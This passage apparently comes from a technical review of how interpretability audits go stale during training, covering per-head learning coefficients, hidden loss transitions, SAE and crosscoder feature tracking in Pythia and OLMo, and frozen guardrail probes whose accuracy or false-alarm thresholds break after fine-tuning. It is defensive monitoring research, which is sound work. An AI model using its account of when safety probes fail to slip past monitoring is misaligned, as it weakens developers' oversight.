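A single LLC for the whole network can hide changes that affect only a few heads. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore estimated it for one head at a time, letting the sampler change only that head's weights (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2024). They could also calculate the loss on other data, such as computer code, to see how much of a head's complexity concerned that data.

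Wang and colleagues applied this to the same kind of two-layer language model. The curves for all the heads began alike and then separated. They grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering method, and the groups matched the heads' functions: attending to the previous token, attending to the current token, induction, and predicting multigrams (common combinations of tokens, possibly with gaps between them). In the second layer, heads with a higher final LLC had memorised more multigrams.

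The two induction heads had almost the same LLC at the end of training, but one had a much higher one when measured on code. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head in turn to see which predictions got worse. The head with the higher LLC on code mattered more for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

#### A head that changed its job

The most useful result for auditors is that, from LM3 onwards, the LLC estimated on a one-layer transformer's predictions fell for the first-layer multigram heads and rose for heads in the second layer. A one-layer transformer can learn only simple multigrams, so Wang and colleagues used this LLC to assess how much the first-layer multigram heads still contributed to predicting them.

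Disabling the heads at different checkpoints supported the idea that their role had changed. At step 8,500, one first-layer head was responsible for a set of multigrams. By the end of training, disabling it mostly affected closing brackets, which a particular second-layer head specialised in. The first-layer head had apparently begun to pass that head information needed for nested brackets. Composition scores between the two groups of heads rose together during LM4.

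The label "multigram head" remained correct throughout, but a description of which multigrams the head predicts would have become outdated. Some of this change may have happened during LM5, where the whole-network analysis found nothing. Wang and colleagues found multigrams moving from the first layer to the second between steps 8,500 and 50,000, and the second-layer heads' LLC on simple multigrams also began to fall in LM5.

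Monitoring every head requires a separate round of sampling for each one, and the choice of data matters. Simple multigrams were a useful choice because Wang and colleagues already suspected that the heads were ceasing to handle them. The researchers trust the order of the estimates but not their exact values. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) extends this approach. It describes each piece of text by a list of susceptibilities, which measure how components respond to small changes in the data, and maps how these lists spread out during training.

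#### The same idea at a billion parameters

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether such measurements follow a mechanism identified independently. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved checkpoints, closes nested brackets. By removing components and altering their outputs, they found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs carry out the task. They then measured the shape of the loss around each component at every checkpoint.

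The usual LLC sampler did not work well at this size. It moved each weight by several times its typical magnitude, which changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues held the sampler close enough to the original weights to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the force holding it there. They instead used the curvature to calculate roughly how many directions in each component's weights the task constrains, which is what an LLC estimate would count if the loss were exactly quadratic.

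Ji and colleagues compared changes in this count with changes in the effect of removing the component. The median correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. They explain that a circuit component grows more important by acting more strongly along directions that the task already constrains, so the count hardly changes. An alarm based on the count could therefore miss the growth of the components that an audit describes.

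The total curvature did better, with a median correlation of 0.51 across all components between a component's curvature and the effect of removing it. But comparing each component's curvature with the typical removal effect across the model gave almost the same result, 0.50, so most of the agreement comes from a trend that all components share. The best and most direct measure was how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly. Its correlation with the effect of removal was 0.97.

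These results come from one synthetic task. Ji and colleagues also ranked the final model's components by an LLC estimate and by the effect of removing them. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 on the synthetic brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Transitions that the average loss hides

Sometimes a phase transition is clearly visible in the loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with three random seeds. Each time, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Two changes happened during this drop. First, some attention heads rapidly specialised in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. This specialisation levelled off while the loss was still falling, and the model began to judge difficult grammar correctly only afterwards.

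To locate such changes in a curve *f*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues looked for the time *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

the change in the curve's rise from one interval of length Δ to the next. For a score that shoots up, this gives the start of the rise.

They also showed that the model needed the specialised heads to learn the difficult grammar. When they penalised attention to grammatically related words during training, the heads did not form and the model did not learn that grammar. An auditor who waited for better grammar before redoing the audit would therefore have been late, as in the earlier grokking example.

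#### Splitting the loss

A drop like BERT's is unusual, since most loss curves are smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that many sudden changes disappear in the average because they happen at different times for different examples. A single example may also depend on several skills, so its own loss curve can be smooth too. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss in both ways:

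1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in weight space in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out directions already found.
2. Discard directions along which the average loss increased over the whole of training, since these mostly reflect the weights swinging back and forth.
3. For each example and each direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it. This estimates how much of the change in loss came from that movement. A correction for curvature makes little difference.
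4. Add up these changes over time, which gives one curve per example and direction.
5. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes, and look for what the examples in a group have in common.

POLCA records how much movement along each direction changes an example's loss, while the ordinary loss shows only the net change. If movement along one direction lowers the loss by 0.20 and movement along another raises it by 0.15, the ordinary loss falls by only 0.05.

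Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated hundreds from tens and units but did not isolate the skill of carrying a digit. In the best group, only 51% of examples involved a carry, compared with 97% when they used POLCA.

The average loss was flat after step 1,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough hidden if it comes after that point. By this definition, 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a hidden breakthrough, and none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. A developer watching the average loss would have believed the model had stopped changing.

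The percentage needs some care because of how the researchers timed breakthroughs. They used the formula from *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, which, as printed, gives the end of the drop on a falling curve, where the slope rises back towards zero. A drop that began before step 1,000 could therefore count as hidden. The formula also returns a time for every curve, however small its largest bend. Noise alone probably does not explain the result, though, since only 3.1% of groups had hidden breakthroughs when the researchers used random directions.

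They then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next word is "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose for similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list, so these changes partly cancel in the average loss.

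POLCA is not yet a practical alarm. It needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the arithmetic model) and the Hessian's main directions, which take a lot of compute to find for large models. Kangaslahti and colleagues also warn that each direction may mix several concepts in superposition. Still, their results are a strong reason not to treat a flat loss as a sign that an audit remains valid.

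### How common are phase transitions?

Critics say researchers have not established true phase transitions outside toy models. The term already had a strict meaning for neural networks in the 1990s. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes theoretical studies from that decade in which a simple network abruptly becomes able to learn once the ratio of examples to weights exceeds a critical value. An S-shaped loss curve in one training run is much weaker evidence of a phase transition.

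There is also a simpler explanation for S-shaped curves. Suppose a mechanism needs two parts with strengths *a* and *b*, and the loss is ½(1 − *ab*)². Each part is useful only to the extent that the other already exists. If both start out small and equal, gradient descent makes their product *p* = *ab* grow according to

d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Starting from *p* = 0.0001, the product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, during which the loss falls by only a fifth. It then takes 2.2 units to reach 0.9, where the loss is almost zero. The parts themselves grow gradually, increasing thirtyfold during the apparent plateau. The induction circuit also needs two kinds of head to work together, so a similar process could explain why its effect appears suddenly and why it starts to form early in LM2.

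The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who worked on several of the LLC papers, replied to this objection before the results on induction heads were ready. He said that a curve like the one above is a dynamical transition, since training lingers near one point where the slope is zero and then moves towards another. He treated whether a Bayesian transition underlies it as a separate question. With enough data, he argued, the main condition for a Bayesian transition is that the later solution has the higher LLC, which researchers can check by estimating it. He agreed that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in non-toy networks, but thought there was good reason to expect them.

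The later results only partly support Murfet. The LLC changed along with the structure of both transformers, but stage LM3 does not meet his condition, because the LLC fell. If the loss fell too, the later solution was both simpler and more accurate, so the preference between it and the earlier solution would not switch as the amount of data grew. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that explaining such stages is an open problem.

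Researchers disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition and, if so, what kind. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that existing theories do not converge on one kind of transition, and that some researchers compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list whether capabilities develop through phase transitions among the questions the field aims to answer.

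An alarm works only if its signal changes when the audit's findings do, but that change need not be a Bayesian transition. It therefore matters more how many changes are abrupt and large enough to see. Timaeus, the research organisation behind much of the LLC work, called it a top priority to find out whether many important structures form in phase transitions, and warned that simple measurements may not reveal them. Proponents of this research expect transitions of many sizes, from a single feature entering superposition to the emergence of learning from context. They accept that the approach could fail if all the transitions that matter for safety are small and take a great deal of computation to find.

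### The missing measurements of feature packing

None of these runs tracked the directions of individual features, so they do not show whether the loss or the LLC changes when a transformer rearranges its superposed features. Attention patterns and composition scores cannot show this either. Like the loss and the LLC, they stay the same under a common rotation of the residual stream, so their agreement with the LLC does not indicate whether frozen probes still work.

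The regression model comes closest to repacking. Near the end of LR2, the directions that represent its inputs and their positions began to collapse into a common, smaller subspace, and during LR3 and LR4 the model came to read its answer from a few dimensions. The model may have packed the same features into less space or dropped some of them; Hoogland and colleagues did not count features. In BERT, the number of dimensions over which the activations vary fell for some time, then rose between the two changes described above. That number does not measure how many features share those dimensions either.

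A fairly small experiment could test the connection. Researchers could fit probes and an SAE to the language model at step 6,500 and apply them unchanged at step 8,500, after the LLC has fallen. They would repeat the test over 2,000 steps within LM5 for comparison. If the old probes failed much more often across LM3, the LLC would have some value as a warning of rearrangement. If they failed equally often in both periods, the LLC's stages would be a poor guide to when an audit needs to be redone.

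## Features followed across the checkpoints of open language models

The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the nearest thing to a list of a language model's features. Several groups have trained SAEs on the public checkpoints of open models to find out which features appear, persist and disappear during training. These studies follow individual directions, unlike the runs in the previous section, so they can show whether a probe fitted at one checkpoint would still work at the next.

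### The same features in new directions

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, studied two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven training checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). At each checkpoint, they trained a separate SAE on each of four layers. They counted a dictionary entry as active if it responded to at least 0.5% of a fixed sample of 20,000 text positions.

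To follow features from one checkpoint to the next, the researchers calculated how strongly the activations of each old entry correlated with those of each new one, then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Paired entries counted as the same feature if their correlation was at least 0.5. An active new entry without a partner counted as a birth, and an old entry without a partner counted as a death.

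The number of new features per step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps (less than 1% of training) and about another tenfold over the rest of training. These rates are averages over long intervals. The first comes from comparing an untrained network with a trained one, and the later ones exclude any feature that appeared and vanished between two checkpoints, so the true decline may be less steep.

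A small group of features, 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one, kept their match in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Most of them (37 and 29, respectively) were already present at step 1,000, when the smaller model's loss was still above 5, compared with about 2.9 at the end.

Stecher and colleagues compared these lasting features with their final state. At step 1,000, each feature's activations across the sample, which show what it responds to, already correlated strongly with its final activations. But the direction that the SAE uses to add the feature to the layer's activations was almost unrelated to the final direction, and it kept moving for most of training.

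Part of this contrast comes from the selection criteria, which required a feature's responses to be stable but allowed its direction to change. The result therefore doesn't show how stable the responses of the other 2,357 active features in Pythia-160M were. It does suggest that a feature can keep its role while its direction changes almost completely.

An auditor's early list of features can therefore stay correct even when the early probes no longer work. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions per layer, and two unrelated directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.04. A probe that stored a feature's direction at step 1,000 would later detect only about 4% of the feature's strength and would respond about as much to many unrelated features.

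#### Putting the early directions back

Stecher and colleagues tested how much the directions matter by running the final models with SAE reconstructions in place of the original activations and giving the lasting features their directions from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one. A rise of 0.96 nats means that the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.6 on geometric average.

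Switching the same features off raised the loss by 0.90 and 0.52 nats. Adding a feature along its old direction was thus at least as harmful as deleting it, so reusing an old steering vector is risky. A probe is more like the SAE's encoder, which reads features from the activations. Restoring only the early encoder directions raised the loss by 0.58 and 0.44 nats.

Most of this damage may come from features that few auditors would care about. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the lasting features had unclear labels, and many of these responded to broken characters and fragments of text. Switching them off raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though with a very wide margin of error. Switching off the 32 features with clearer labels, such as those for words that link clauses, barely raised it. Stecher and colleagues did not break down the damage from restoring old directions by how clear the labels were.

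The test also does not show that the early SAE found the right directions for the early model, because a badly fitted direction from step 1,000 would do damage in the final model too. A useful control would be to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint from different random seeds and compare the directions of their matched entries. If those directions disagreed nearly as much as directions from different checkpoints, the apparent movement between checkpoints would mostly be noise from the SAEs.

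Narrow features are even harder to judge. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features in the quarter with the broadest responses at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with only 0.6% of those in the narrowest quarter. The matching procedure may have missed some narrow features that survived. A feature that responds to 100 of the 20,000 positions gives little data for a correlation, and features that responded to fewer did not count as active.

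### How a network keeps up with its own features

If directions move so far, one might expect the model's later layers to misread them too. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analyse a toy model that shows why this need not happen. Each feature *i* has a strength *f*ᵢ and a direction φᵢ. A readout *w* plays the part of the later layers and predicts

*ŷ* = Σᵢ (*w* · φᵢ) *f*ᵢ.

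Suppose the network trains on the squared difference between *ŷ* and the correct answer *y*, with learning rate η. Let *e*ᵢ be the average of (*y* − *ŷ*) *f*ᵢ, which measures how much of the remaining error goes together with feature *i*. Their result for one average training step can then be written as

Δφᵢ = η *e*ᵢ *w* and Δ*w* = η Σᵢ *e*ᵢ φᵢ.

Training moves the feature in the direction of the readout, and the readout in the direction of a weighted sum of the features, so the two adapt to each other. An auditor's frozen probe is not updated, so it can stop detecting its feature even while the loss keeps falling.

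The formula also gives zero movement for a feature that never occurs in the new training data, because *f*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ are then both zero. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks weights, can still make the feature fade. Masip and colleagues optimise the feature directions themselves, but in a real network many features depend on the same weights, so training on one can move another.

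They distinguish a feature that has lost its share of the layer, which no later readout can fully recover, from one that has only moved relative to its readout, where realignment can repair the damage. Stecher and colleagues report cosines for single features, which cannot distinguish a common rotation from independent movement.

### A collapse during a smooth fall in loss

In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. The validation loss fell steadily over the same period, so an alarm based on it would not have gone off. Stecher and colleagues also measured simple properties of the layer's activations, including effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the activations spread.

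| Step | Active SAE features | Effective rank | Average length of activations | Largest single activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 838 | 191 | 83.9 | 105 |
| 40,000 | 578 | 85 | 93.9 | 138 |
| 80,000 | 612 | 84 | 62.0 | 108 |
| 120,000 | 39 | 28 | 98.8 | 15 |
| 143,000 | 37 | 13 | 108.0 | 15 |

All three measurements changed sharply along with the number of features. They require only a few thousand activations per checkpoint and no SAE. The average length rose in one layer and fell in the other three.

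Effective rank alone would have been a poor warning sign. It fell even lower, to 6, in a middle layer of Pythia-410M, yet the SAE there continued to work and the layer kept some of its lasting features. The drop in the largest activation was more distinctive, but the evidence for it is one event in one model, identified after it happened.

The collapse does not prove that the model lost more than 500 features either, because the SAE described this layer very badly by the end of training. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much SAE training still gave only 38 active features. The activations had gathered in a few dimensions closely tied to the model's output, where this type of SAE no longer worked. A developer who had audited that layer would have had to redo the audit whether or not the model had lost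 those features.

It is also unclear how sudden the change was, because the two checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart, more than a quarter of the run. A collapse within 100 steps and a steady decline over 40,000 would give the same two numbers. Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in this period, so researchers could measure the change at the checkpoints in between without training a new model.

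### One dictionary for several checkpoints

With separate SAEs, a failed match looks the same as a death followed by a birth. A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary from several checkpoints at once. For each input it combines the activations *x*_c from every checkpoint *c* into one list of feature strengths, and then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list:

*f* = ReLU( Σ_c *E*_c *x*_c + *b* ), *x̂*_c = *D*_c *f* + *b*_c.

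Each checkpoint has its own encoder *E*_c and its own table of directions *D*_c. A feature has the same strength at every checkpoint for a given input, but its direction and length can differ between checkpoints. If its length is near zero at the first checkpoint and large at the second, the feature appeared between the two.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. To find which features help a model choose the right verb form, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is", they estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct form. They then divided the feature's effect at each checkpoint by its total effect over all three checkpoints to get each checkpoint's share.

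| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on this kind of grammar rose from chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. It then levelled off, but the features the model relied on kept changing, generally from particular words towards whole grammatical classes. A developer who waited for accuracy to change would have missed all of these later changes in features. In BLOOM, features for single languages merged into features shared by several.

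Bayazit and colleagues got a better signal by calculating the average cosine similarity between two checkpoints' activations on the same inputs. In OLMo, this kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion. Unlike CKA, the measure doesn't allow for rotation, so it would also change if all directions rotated together.

However, they used this similarity and accuracy to choose which checkpoints to study, so their results can't show how much the features change while both signals are steady. The crosscoders take relatively little compute at this size, roughly 12 hours on one GPU for three checkpoints.

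#### Changes that a shared dictionary can hide

Sharing one list of strengths is a drawback for audits because no single list can describe a feature both before and after it gradually changes what it responds to. The crosscoder has to blend the two versions or give each its own entry. Separate entries make it look as if one feature disappeared and a new one formed.

Comparing the lengths of a crosscoder's entries can fail to detect a rotation. Suppose a crosscoder is trained on the pentagon from the earlier examples before and after a 90° turn. Five entries of constant length can reconstruct both checkpoints perfectly, even though all five frozen probes fail. The shares in the table above would not reveal the turn either, because they measure the size of each feature's effect. Detecting it would require comparing each entry's directions at the two checkpoints, both of which the crosscoder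 provides.

#### The output matrix

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to weights instead of activations. They fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the output matrix, which converts a model's last activations into a score for every token. They combined six kinds of change, including changes in the length and direction of the entries, into one measure. In three sizes of Pythia, this measure peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Twenty of the 21 dictionaries they fitted to Pythia picked out this window.

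Simple measures of how far the matrix had moved, which need no dictionary, peaked slightly earlier, at the checkpoints for step 256 or 512. The result is less clear for the larger OLMo-2-7B, where the main change came 1% to 3% of the way through the first stage of training but was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

The window in Pythia includes the end of the learning-rate warmup, the early period when developers gradually increase the size of the training steps. However, the end of warmup may not be a reliable signal for timing an audit. When He and colleagues halved the warmup in a small model with 31 million parameters, its features peaked at the same time as before. Changing the learning rate of the output matrix did change when they peaked.

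The choice of checkpoints also affects the results of such a study. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

They also found that the model's outputs can lag behind its internal state. In Pythia-6.9B, a new probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's subject-verb agreement was still at chance. A behavioural test at that point would have suggested there was nothing to audit.

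### Expansion and compression

Effective rank also appears in a study that covers much more of training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured it in OLMo and Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variance along the *i*-th main direction of the activations, the effective rank is

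exp( −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ ).

It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and the number of dimensions if the variance is spread evenly.

Li and colleagues found three phases. During the learning-rate warmup, the activations quickly collapse onto a few directions. They then expand, with the effective rank growing two- to threefold, while the model's predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in its training data. In the third phase the activations contract again, and the model gets much better at answering factual questions. The loss falls almost steadily throughout, so the loss curve doesn't show when the expansion or the later contraction begins. The larger OLMo-2 model went through more expansions and contractions later.

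Similar changes occur after pretraining. Fine-tuning on example answers or on human preferences expanded the activations, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers compressed them.

These phases are easy to track, but effective rank does not count features. The square, pentagon and hexagon in the toy network all spread their activations evenly over two dimensions, so all three have an effective rank of exactly 2. Rotating all the features together also leaves effective rank unchanged. It can fall just because one existing feature has become much stronger, so a change from expansion to compression is at most a reason to test some old probes.

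### How much noise a probe can tolerate

Accuracy is a coarse measure for a new probe because it often reaches its ceiling early. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) proposes adding random noise to the activations and recording the noise level at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. A low level means the property the probe detects is fragile.

Reblitz-Richardson fitted new probes at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, 1,000 steps apart. The probes had to distinguish sentences about morally loaded acts, such as betraying someone, from sentences about neutral ones, such as greeting someone. Average accuracy reached 94% by step 4,000 and hardly changed through step 36,000. Over the same period, the noise level the probes could tolerate fell from 18.3 to 4.7.

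Most of this seemingly large hidden change comes from the size of the activations. When Reblitz-Richardson measured the noise relative to the activations in each layer, the level stayed nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0. The paper still recommends unscaled noise for comparing checkpoints at the same layer, but its own result counts against this, since the size of the activations evidently changes between checkpoints too.

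A change in the scale of the activations can still make a frozen probe fail. Suppose a probe outputs 4 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, and its threshold is 2. If all activations shrink to a third of their size, the output of 4 drops to about 1.3 and the probe misses the property every time. Tracking the average size of the activations would be a simpler way to detect this than a noise test.

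Probes on three fine-tuned copies of the model all reached 74% or 75% accuracy, but the copies differed in noise tolerance. The copy trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" was the most fragile, and its training loss had also fallen the furthest, from 5.5 to 1.0. Correcting for activation size removed about two-thirds of the difference in fragility, and the rest was barely distinguishable from zero.

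A more basic limitation for audits is that every checkpoint gets a new probe. The noise is also equally strong in all directions, so rotating the whole representation does not change the result. The noise level can therefore stay steady even if a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint no longer works.

### How much turnover comes from the SAEs

Separately trained SAEs can differ even when the model has not changed. He et al. cite work in which SAEs trained with different random seeds learned partly different features. If two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint shared only 70% of their features, a comparison between two checkpoints would show about 30% turnover even if the model had not changed between them. Only turnover above that level would be evidence of change.

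Researchers have established ways to measure this baseline. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts a feature as paired if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some feature in the other SAE. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds, the number of lasting features varied by at most 12%, but the features themselves could still differ or point in different directions.

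Dictionary entries can respond to sensible inputs even when their directions have little to do with the model's own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stay at random values. An SAE with frozen random directions explained 27% of the variance in the activations, compared with 81% for a fully trained one. Yet its best single entries predicted labelled properties with 71% accuracy, compared with 77% for the trained SAE. This is another reason to be cautious about the finding that responses settle long before directions do.

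More closely spaced checkpoints would help distinguish jumps from gradual change, but most studies use few checkpoints. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trains SAEs at six checkpoints of a Japanese-English model, each about ten times as far into training as the one before, so the last interval covers roughly 90% of the run.

### Similarity scores beside feature tracking

The most direct test of an alarm would plot its signal next to feature turnover in the same training run. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) come close in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, though with a small image classifier instead of a language model. They trained it for 300 epochs (passes through its training images) and fitted SAEs to its layers throughout.

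Järve and colleagues followed each feature in two ways. They applied the old SAE unchanged to the new activations, which is much like testing a frozen probe, and they looked for the best match in a newly trained SAE. A feature that fails the first test and passes the second has probably moved, so comparing the two scores could distinguish a stale probe from a lost feature. But they kept only the higher score, because they wanted to know whether a feature still existed. They found that features often moved to earlier layers, mostly near the start of training, and that deeper layers settled sooner.

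Järve and colleagues also calculated the linear CKA between one of the deeper layers after the first epoch and every layer at checkpoints over 120 epochs. CKA followed the general trend, but some individual features from that layer lasted, while others faded or moved to another layer. This agrees with the earlier calculations, in which CKA hardly changed when a few probes went stale. But they compared the plots by eye, for a handful of features in one training run, and did not report how often a drop in CKA coincided with a loss of features.

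No published study appears to compare an LLC curve with SAE feature turnover in the same run, and none of the studies in this section calculates SVCCA. Researchers could start with Pythia-160M by estimating the LLC and both similarity scores every 1,000 steps between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the last layer's dictionary collapsed, and checking which changed first.

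## Old probes and dictionaries tested on updated models

A developer who has updated a model needs to know whether the probes and dictionaries from the last audit still work. Most studies of pretraining checkpoints provide only indirect evidence, because they fit new dictionaries or probes at each checkpoint. A more direct test is to apply the old probes and dictionaries to the updated model.

### Probes after quantization and fine-tuning

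Duan ran this test in June 2026 on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four kinds of linear probe used the activations at the end of each prompt. Three were for detecting harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and the fourth, the refusal probe, was for telling unsafe prompts from harmless ones that resemble them.

Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven were types of fine-tuning. Three used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Three more merged those additional weights into the model. The last used QLoRA, which trains the additional weights on top of a quantized model.

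Each test combined a model, a kind of probe, an update, one of six layers and one of five samples of the training data. This gave 2,520 tests, after Duan left out three kinds of quantization that were unavailable for Gemma. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

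| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs and seem to also preserve its activations, while fine-tuning does not constrain the activations.

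The 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from only eight distinct sets of trained weights, four per model, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. Merged models don't count as distinct because merging changes where the additional weights are stored but not what they do, and they broke almost exactly the same probes as the unmerged models. However, Duan repeated one kind of fine-tuning with three random seeds, and the median changes in AUC differed by at most 0.024.

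Some probes were much more fragile than others. Across all updates, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of cells for the privacy probes, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rates include the quantized models, where drops this large were rare. On the fine-tuned models alone, at least 82% of the privacy cells had a drop this large.

The topic of the fine-tuning did not reliably predict which probes would fail. Training on privacy did the most damage to privacy probes, but training on safety and refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable. Duan suggests that personal information may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. If so, CKA and SVCCA are least sensitive to the changes most likely to break probes, since both can overlook low-variance directions.

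#### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict the drops before testing the updated model. The predictors used facts such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart its two classes were in the original activations. Duan compared these predictors with lookup tables of average drops.

When the predictors had never seen a family of updates, their rankings of the drops correlated at 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best table. For an unseen model, the correlations were closer, at 0.67 and 0.64, which is unsurprising with only two models. A developer with time to recheck 30% of the cells would have found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by following the predictor than by using a table or choosing at random.

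Most of this accuracy came from four simple facts: the model, probe, update and layer. These alone gave a correlation of 0.67, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.70. This is a demanding baseline for the loss, the LLC and the similarity scores, which are worth monitoring only if they improve on what the developer already knows, such as the fact that somebody has fine-tuned the model.

#### Repair by realignment

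In 42 cells, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models' activations. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so the models usually still represented the property.

Duan then tested repairs in order of increasing effort: realignment, recalibrating the probe's scores, training a small probe on a few labels, and retraining in full. Of 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or raised AUC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but typical results were much better. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment restored them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the same inputs across the two models.

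### A good ranking with a bad threshold

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. A deployed monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm, and an update can make the old threshold wrong without changing the ranking. Duan's data contain a hint of this problem. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but the share of positive examples they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 0.117.

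In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze the threshold as well as the probe. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then applied 16 public model updates, which gave 18 test cases. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

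An update can raise a probe's false positive rate without changing its AUC. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies about 2.3 standard deviations above their average. If an update then raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only about one standard deviation above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

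CKA and SVCCA cannot detect such a shift if it comes from adding the same vector to every activation, because both methods subtract the average first. They cannot detect rotations either. In practice, the updates also changed the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim could account for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 using only the mean and standard deviation of the scores after the update in about 90% of 63 cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had moved substantially.

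They turned this into a check that needs only stored harmless prompts. The developer scores the prompts with the updated model and estimates the false-alarm rate from the new mean and standard deviation of the scores. In the first phase of their study, the check caught 92% of the damaging changes and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on two of Duan's AUC criteria caught only 2% of the damaging changes.

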